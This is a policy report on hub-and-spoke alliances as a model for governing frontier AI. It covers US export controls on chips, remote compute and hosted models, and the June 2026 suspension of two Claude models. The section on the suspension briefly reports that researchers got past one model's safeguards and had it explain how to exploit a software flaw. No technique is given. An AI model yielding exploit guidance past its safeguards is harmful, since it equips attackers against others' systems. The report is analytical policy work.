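# Hub-and-spoke alliances for governing frontier AI

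## What a hub-and-spoke alliance is

A hub-and-spoke alliance joins one strong state, the hub, to several weaker states, the spokes, through separate relationships, with few ties among the weaker states. The term comes from the study of military alliances, especially the treaties that the United States made in Asia and the Pacific after the Second World War. In AI governance, it describes an arrangement in which one state makes the final decisions about frontier models (the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), while other states take part on unequal terms. Most writing on AI describes such arrangements without using the term, so the label usually comes from analysts rather than the signatories.

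In this report, the lead state, or hub, is the state that can allow or stop the training or release of frontier models when its partners disagree. A partner state, or spoke, is tied to the lead state by the alliance but has fewer decision rights. Final authority is the power to make a decision that no other member can overturn. Standing is what a partner can claim by right. It may be only information or a hearing before the decision, or it may extend to access, a vote or a veto.

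### The American treaties in Asia

The United States signed a defence treaty with the Philippines in August 1951 and, within weeks, one with Australia and New Zealand together and another with Japan. South Korea followed in 1953 and the Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan, in 1954. Historians call these alliances the San Francisco System, after the city where Japan signed its peace treaty. In Cha and Myers's *Powerplay*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, the political scientist Victor Cha compares the system to a bicycle wheel in which the great power is the hub and each spoke is one bilateral alliance, "with not much interaction among the spokes". In Europe, by contrast, the United States had helped to build NATO, a single collective defence organisation whose members all have obligations to one another.

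In *Powerplay* (2010), Cha argues that the United States built its alliances in Asia differently from those in Europe because it wanted control. He uses "powerplay" for an unequal alliance that the stronger side designs to give itself as much control as possible over what the smaller ally does. Cha used to teach his students structural reasons for the difference. Europe was one continuous land theatre with two opposed powers, while Asia was part continent and part ocean, China complicated the contest as a third power, and the countries of the region hardly traded with one another. He also mentioned race, since American planners found it hard to imagine Asian governments as equals. He later came to think that these explanations left out Washington's choice itself.

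Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan were fierce anti-communists who wanted to reconquer territory, and either might have dragged the United States into a war on the Asian mainland. Governments normally keep their distance from such allies, but Washington thought it would have to come to their rescue anyway, because it believed in the domino theory, that one small country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. So the Truman and Eisenhower administrations bound each ally closely, made it dependent on American aid, and adjusted the aid when the ally looked ready to act alone. Cha's archival research found, for example, that Eisenhower refused to approve a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Cha thinks this works best one ally at a time, with no committee in which the allies can vote, though he concedes that the pressure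 sometimes failed.

Izumikawa (2020), in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System*, calls the system an unintended consequence of interactions in which Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had a part. Some of Cha's own evidence supports this view. When the American diplomat John Foster Dulles suggested a grouping of Pacific maritime states that would include Japan, Australia and New Zealand declined because they still feared Japan, and Japan declined because it knew that they did. On the other hand, Rhee, Chiang and President Quirino of the Philippines each proposed some kind of Asian NATO, and Washington showed little enthusiasm. Control therefore seems a good explanation for Korea and Taiwan but a weaker one for Japan, where distrust among neighbours was a large part of the cause. A hub can form without the lead state setting out to build one, as long as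 each partner trusts that state more than it trusts the other partners.

The United States also had leverage over its Asian allies rather than final authority. Eisenhower could withhold planes from Chiang, but Chiang still decided what to do without them. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* cites the political scientist David Lake, who places alliances at the loose end of a scale of security relationships because members keep full authority over their own decisions. A lead state in AI would have more authority if the developers and their computers were on its territory, because it would decide about them under its own law. Its partners would be asking for a say in its decisions.

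The hub-and-spoke system has changed since the Cold War. Cha describes groups of three and four states that grew out of the bilateral treaties, such as the grouping of the United States, Japan and Australia. *Networking hegemony*, the introduction to a journal issue on East Asian alliances, describes a "networked security architecture" in which bilateral ties overlap with small-group and multilateral ones. Small Wars Journal's *From Hub-and-Spokes Alliances to Operational Coalition Warfare in Northeast Asia* (2026) describes the older system more favorably than Cha does, as durable and as preserving the allies' sovereignty. Ties among the spokes can thus grow while one state remains much the strongest, so an alliance's structure and the authority within it need to be assessed separately.

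### Trading autonomy for security

The standard explanation for why a weaker state accepts such terms comes from a 1991 article by the political scientist James Morrow. He proposed that many alliances are exchanges of two different goods, security and autonomy, whereas an older theory treated alliances as states combining their forces against a common threat. In the definitions Miyaoka quotes, security is a state's ability to preserve the current settlement of issues it doesn't want changed, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. An alliance is asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy. The major power offers protection, and in return the minor power provides military bases or influence over its foreign and domestic policy. The 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan comes close to making this exchange explicit: Article 5 commits both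 to act against an armed attack on territory under Japan's administration, and Article 6 grants American forces the use of bases in Japan.

Morrow tested the model statistically on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He argued that asymmetric alliances should outlast symmetric ones, partly because what the weaker ally contributes does not depend on its strength. A base is equally useful to the major power whether the host's army grows or shrinks. When two equals pool their forces, a change in either one's strength upsets the bargain.

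Miyaoka's objection comes from Japan's later history. Japanese military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and defence guidelines in 1978, 1997 and 2015 successively widened what Japan's forces do alongside American ones. Japan therefore supplies security as well as conceding autonomy, a combination Morrow's definition leaves out. Morrow also predicted that an ally with growing capabilities would demand more autonomy, yet the area of the American bases in Japan changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Miyaoka suggests this may be because the bases serve both sides. The Japanese government regards the troops there as a tripwire that would automatically bring the United States into a war. A concession that looks like a loss of autonomy can therefore also give the partner some influence over the lead state. Miyaoka presents this single country's history as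 material for new hypotheses, so it qualifies Morrow's model without replacing it.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Each member of an alliance fears abandonment and entrapment by the other. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, took these terms from Michael Mandelbaum and built a theory on them. Abandonment happens when an ally leaves or withholds its support. Entrapment happens when an ally pulls a state into a conflict in which the state has little or no interest. Reducing one risk can increase the other. Firm support keeps an ally from leaving but may embolden it to take risks, while limiting support restrains the ally but gives it a reason to seek other allies.

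Snyder concluded that a state has more bargaining power over its ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous than when it is firm. A lead state at the hub of an alliance therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague if it wants influence. But Snyder thought the stronger side was dependent too. Western Europe relied on American forces for its defence, while the United States needed Western Europe indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power.

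Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weaker allies can fear abandonment and entrapment at once, and more acutely than the stronger side fears either, because they lack the means to prevent or escape them. Scholars usually attribute the fear of abandonment to weak allies and the fear of entrapment to strong ones. The paper covers three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18, in which South Korea risked a war that Washington might start. They argue that a weak ally in that position consults inside the alliance, gathers support from other countries and offers the adversary inducements to negotiate, while having to reassure its protector of its loyalty.

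There is less evidence for the strong side's fear. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally and the United States then fought a war for it. American governments did attach conditions to alliances they considered risky. The treaty with Taiwan, for instance, covered the strait area but not the mainland territory that Chiang claimed. The lack of known cases may mean that the conditions worked, or that the danger was never large. There is a clearer example of abandonment, because the United States ended the same treaty in 1979.

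Both fears apply to AI. A partner is abandoned when it loses access to models that its companies and ministries have come to rely on. It could be entrapped if a training run it had no power to stop leads to an accident, or if a rival retaliates for export controls it adopted at the lead state's request.

### Training, release and access

A frontier model consists of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights (Tran, *Brokerage in the Black Box*, 2026). The developer trains a model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through it while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. This long computation is called a training run.

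The training run needs compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of American semiconductor diplomacy, the chips' most important features are the cores that do the matrix arithmetic and the fast memory that keeps the weights close to those cores. A finished model also needs compute every time somebody uses it.

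A developer releases a model by making it available to others. It can hand over the weights, to the public or to chosen recipients, and whoever holds them can run the model independently. Or it can keep the weights and sell hosted access, where users send requests to its servers and receive answers. Other software usually connects to those servers through an application programming interface (API). Governments can try to regulate either route. Tran cites a recommendation by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration to restrict the weights of some models where the risks of wide availability sufficiently outweigh the benefits. The suggested means include regulated APIs and export licensing, under which a developer needs government permission to send a controlled item abroad or provide access to it there.

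Hosted access gives the lead state leverage that Eisenhower lacked. When he withheld planes from Chiang, Chiang could keep flying the ones he had until the parts ran out. Model weights are like delivered aircraft, but even harder to take back because the recipient can copy them. Chips installed in a partner's own data centres also stay there. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can close every account in a country at once, and the partner cannot stockpile access beforehand. The partner keeps the code and documents the model has already produced, but cannot use it to produce more. An arms embargo usually leaves a state some time to bargain or find another supplier before its equipment fails, while a partner that loses hosted access may have no such time.

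A partner that loses access to today's frontier model might be able to build its equal later at far lower cost, though the frontier will probably have moved on by then. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

### Four questions for any arrangement

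Four questions show whether an arrangement for governing frontier AI is a hub:

1. Who can stop a training run?
2. Who can stop a release?
3. Can the partners overrule that decision?
4. Do the partners deal with each other, or only with the lead state?

Partners may want to overrule the lead state either to go ahead with something it refuses or to halt something it permits. A veto helps them only to halt. If partners hold a veto over release, the lead state can still block any model, but it can no longer approve one alone. Dealings among partners are a matter of degree, as the later history of the Asian alliances shows.

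The table applies the questions to four simplified arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can stop training? | Who can stop release? | Can others overrule? | Dealings among the other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely national project | The national government | The national government | No | Outside the project |
| One-state-one-vote body | A majority of members | A majority of members | A majority can outvote any member | All members meet together |
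| Two-power agreement | Each power, at home | Each power, for its own models | Neither power can overrule the other | Outside the agreement |
| US-led coalition | The United States, at home | The United States, for its own developers' models | No | Some, with the main ties running to Washington |

A purely national project has a hub but no spokes. Foreign customers may buy access to its models, but they are not partners because they have no standing in the project. A one-state-one-vote body formally has no lead state, but it is weak at enforcement. If one member hosts all the data centres and ignores a vote, the vote is in effect only advisory. Bodies with weighted votes, such as those that some proposals model on the satellite consortium Intelsat, fall between this and a hub-and-spoke alliance. In a two-power agreement, each state keeps final authority at home and has none over the other.

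Institutional proposals do not always specify who could halt a particular training run, and an institution's function alone does not settle this. Ho and colleagues, for example, sketched four international bodies and sorted them by function: one to build expert consensus, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access, and one to conduct safety research.

The US-led coalition fits the definition best, provided that the US government can stop the training and release of frontier AI models at home. An existing coalition may have a hub-and-spoke structure without governing either training or release. One example is Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on semiconductor supply from December 2025. In the Elcano Royal Institute's reading, it lets Washington decide who gets access.

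Who controls training and who controls release are separate questions because different governments can have authority over each. Suppose a company based in one country trains a model in another, on chips that the home country licensed for export. The host country can stop the run by shutting down the data centre. The home country can refuse licences for more chips, or forbid the company to offer the finished model abroad. Neither government controls both steps alone. The distinction also matters for safety. If a state blocks a release, the weights remain on the developer's servers, where staff can keep using them and a thief might copy them. Partners who could vote only on release would have no say over those risks, and a state with power only over training could prevent the next model but could not decide who uses existing ones.

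## The powers that give the lead state the final say

The United States can cut off foreign access to a frontier model far more easily than it can stop an American company from training one. No federal statute gives an agency express power to approve or halt a domestic training run, but export law lets the executive branch decide what leaves the country and what foreign nationals may receive. Export law applies, with varying force, to the design and sale of chips, the data centres abroad that house them, model weights, and hosted access to models. In June 2026 the White House added a formally voluntary review of new models before release.

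### Export licences and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control exports of commodities, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most of these controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a company needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can also review applications. Under the regulations, the agencies have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, excluding some delays, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions.

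American export controls also apply outside the United States. BIS can require a licence when goods move from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or change hands or uses within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Under the foreign direct product rule, it also controls some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. Without that rule, BIS would have much less control over AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

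A company makes a "deemed export" when it shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations count this as an export to that person's country, though permanent residents of the United States are exempt. An AI developer may therefore need a licence before some of its own engineers can see certain files. According to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the June 2026 order on two Claude models also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

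BIS can move quickly because Congress exempted most export-control work from the duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. A new rule can bind companies on the day BIS publishes it. Congress also exempted most of this work from the statute under which companies usually challenge agency decisions in court. BIS can require a single company to get a licence for particular items, recipients or destinations by sending it an "is informed" letter.

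### Chip design and sale

BIS controls AI chips mainly by their performance, and the strictest requirements concern China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 on companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Their subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a branch in Singapore. BIS presented the guidance as confirming a rule in force since November 2023.

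BIS can approve exports that require a licence, and it can loosen its licensing policy as well as tighten it. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A partner state that had turned down Chinese business at Washington's request would have had no vote on that change.

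BIS also has power over chip designers, through the few factories that can make their chips. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise in a way the regulations allow. If it can't, and the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status, the factory needs a licence to hand the chip over anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that since November 2026 only designers based in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries can be "authorized". Israel is outside those groups, so an Israeli designer without approved status faces immediate disruption. Washington can thus affect which foreign companies become alternatives to Nvidia, as well as who may buy from Nvidia.

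### Data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a company could get around the chip controls by renting computing power. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. A 2023 rule required licences for exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers.

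BIS announced a rule on this practice on 15 November 2026. Companies had to comply from 19 November, when the rule was published, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's press release (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

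The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

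The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold in H100s is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 chips

The Vanguard USA repeats a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 chips. If each chip were twice as powerful, half as many would reach the limit. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit BIS set is low enough to catch customers far from the frontier. BIS also adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share their work, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing across sites.

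Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the operator cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale found no exemption for foreign data centres that American companies run.

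The largest extension of American authority covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if an operator starts selling capacity above the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that operators that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

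It is unclear whether the 2018 Act allows all of this. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the seller was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a new law. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The legal basis looks firmer for new shipments, which are plainly exports, than for the services an operator sells with chips it already owns.

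BIS also has no practical way to switch off a data centre in Malaysia. An operator that ignores the rule can keep its machines running, but it risks losing the next shipment and spare parts. The Commerce Department has reserved the option of responding to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or additions to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. After consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five for which the rule newly requires chip licences (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rule gives the countries concerned no part in that decision.

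### Model weights

BIS no longer has a specific control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list in January 2025, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule then deleted the entry for weights and the provision that extended it to models made abroad with American technology.

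The general export regulations still cover unpublished software and technology, even when no entry on the control list describes it, and BIS could try to block a particular transfer because of its recipient or intended use. However, the regulations generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely, so export control has little effect once a developer posts a model's weights on the internet. The decision to publish therefore rests mostly with the developer, and a government that wanted to prevent publication would have to act beforehand.

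According to an article in Just Security, a foreign adversary that obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. BIS's removal of the control has had less effect than one might expect, because the leading American developers mostly keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. But the companies are free to decide otherwise, and a partner state could benefit if one did.

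### Hosted access

The government can act fastest on hosted access, but the law there is less settled. A user abroad receives the model's answers but not its weights or software, so under BIS's old reasoning about cloud computing, the provider has exported nothing.

A model's answers can themselves be exports if they contain controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country obtaining such information through a model's public interface. This would be a better justification for blocking certain answers or users than for suspending a whole model for every foreigner.

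In June 2026, the US government invoked export controls to keep two Claude models from "any foreign national", according to the order quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are crimes, so a provider that doubts the legality of such an order has a strong reason to obey it first and challenge it later. Foreign customers lose access in the meantime, even if the order turns out to be unlawful.

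The November 2026 rule also indirectly affects hosted models. Holland & Knight note that, according to BIS's explanation, the rule covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but is "providing SI models to" a Chinese company. (SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.) If a European developer rents enough chips in a Singapore data centre and sells model access to customers in China, the data centre could therefore need an American licence.

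### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with cybersecurity, and its third section sets up a review of new AI models. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lays out the following steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, such as their ability to break into computer systems.
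2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that receive early access.

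The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on how long the early-access stage can last. The order also does not define a trusted partner. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the example of a company that runs critical infrastructure. The order has no provision for allied governments to be partners or to help select them.

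The test is also narrow. At least as the order is worded, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer may have trouble predicting whether its next model will qualify, though agencies may share their assessments with it "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

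The order states that it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. But that statement applies only to the section on model review, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. BIS could therefore still apply export controls to a model that a developer had withheld from review, or to one that had passed it.

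### The August framework and the dispute over licensing

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Officials briefed a handful of companies and told them that the text would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that companies that were not briefed would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion over who counted as a trusted partner.

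Critics from different political camps say the result amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case, mainly from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It limited the release at the government's request and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress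 concludes that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

The administration can answer that its order rules out mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the request. The Congressional Research Service, writing the day after the Axios report, also described the order as stopping short of formal licensing. GPT-5.6 launched before the framework was final, so the launch is evidence of the government's influence over developers, not of what the framework contains. The order left export law untouched, so the Center for American Progress's claim that the June export controls contradict it seems too strong.

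Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a product, and releasing it without permission is illegal. In the GPT-5.6 case, the developer seems to have needed permission, but nobody has shown that release without it would have been illegal. That difference matters more to a developer willing to risk a confrontation than to a customer in Berlin or Seoul, who waited twelve days either way. Informal control may even be worse for partner states, because a licensing statute would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal, while the framework has no published criteria.

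It is also unknown whether the framework limits what developers may share with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the question as unanswered on 13 October. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.) The only concrete indication so far is a Reuters report from the day before, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). According to the *Telegraph*, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and then reversed its decision.

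The account comes from one newspaper. The companies and the President's spokespeople did not immediately comment, and Reuters does not connect the request to the framework. If the account is accurate, Britain had no right to early access and depended on Washington's consent, even though it is a close ally with one of the best-known testing bodies in the world.

### Limits at home and in partners' markets

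Export law gives the government little control over a training run in the United States. If a company trains a model in Texas on chips it bought in California, nothing crosses a border. BIS could use the deemed-export rules to keep foreign engineers off the work, which would slow some developers considerably, but American staff could continue. Executive Order 14409 does not fill this gap, because it disclaims mandatory licensing for developing models as well as for releasing them.

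The government has only promises from companies for the training stage. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check those controls, and accept outside audits. The accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments lets an official order a company to stop training. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and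 court review.

The United States therefore fits the definition of a lead state well for foreign access, and fairly well for release, where it relies partly on pressure. For training, it has final authority only in the sense that no foreign government can overrule it. A partner that fears an accident during an American training run would have to persuade Washington to act, and Washington might have no clear legal power to do so.

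Partner states also keep authority over their own territory, so a host government can directly regulate data centres that the United States tries to regulate from abroad. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. These disclosures would give Malaysia information that BIS would otherwise have to obtain from exporters and operators.

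The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all the leading chatbots. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore restrict Europeans' access to a model even if the United States has approved its release.

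The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but it cannot obtain one that the US government has withheld or stop a developer from training one that it never offers in Europe. Its influence on American developers comes from the size of the European market. A company that wants to sell one version of a model everywhere may change it to satisfy the Commission, but a company that would rather avoid the trouble can release the model only outside Europe.

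## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not disclose the order's text, so the public record is mostly Anthropic's statements and reporting by journalists who saw the letters.

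### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had treated its Mythos models as dangerous from the start because they can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In April it gave the first model only to 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers gained similar abilities. By early June it had extended this programme, called Project Glasswing, to many more organisations, including some abroad.

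On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

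On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* reports that the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he called the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

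The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

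Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the written order. On Axios's timeline, the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours before that order arrived. The press accounts attribute the figure to people on Anthropic's side. The company did not mention it in its own statements, writing only that the order took effect immediately.

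In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

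### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order still let American citizens in the United States use both models, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could probably have blocked most requests from abroad, but the order also covered foreigners inside the country, and location would not distinguish a French engineer in Texas from an American colleague. Every mistake carried penalties, so the only sure way to comply was to close both models to everyone.

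As Froman points out, the order barred some of the Anthropic employees who built and maintain the models, so the company might have struggled to run a service for Americans even if it could have identified which users were American.

Officials may have wanted this result. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that the aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while the government assessed them, rather than to single out Britain or Europe. That would fit the official's account of Friday morning. No statute plainly allows an agency to recall an AI model from the American market, but an export order that Anthropic could obey only by shutting the models down had the same effect.

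### The competing explanations

Anthropic says that the order followed Amazon's report, and it disputes the report's importance. In the company's tests, less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so barring foreigners from Fable 5 would not have kept that ability from China. Anthropic has an obvious interest in disputing the report's importance, but Katie Moussouris, an outside specialist who runs the firm Luta Security, agreed with the company. She read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

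Administration officials stressed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the June executive order on AI. That accusation is hard to assess because the executive order was only a week old when Fable 5 came out, and agencies had not yet designed the voluntary review it called for. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

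The other main explanation concerns South Korea. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

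*Wired* identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom says there is "no basis" for linking it with China. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that all three of the country's big carriers denied any connection to the order. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. If so, any leak through that firm had stopped before the order. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

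Some observers suspect that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply chain risk. The quarrel may have made officials less patient, but nobody has produced evidence that it caused the order.

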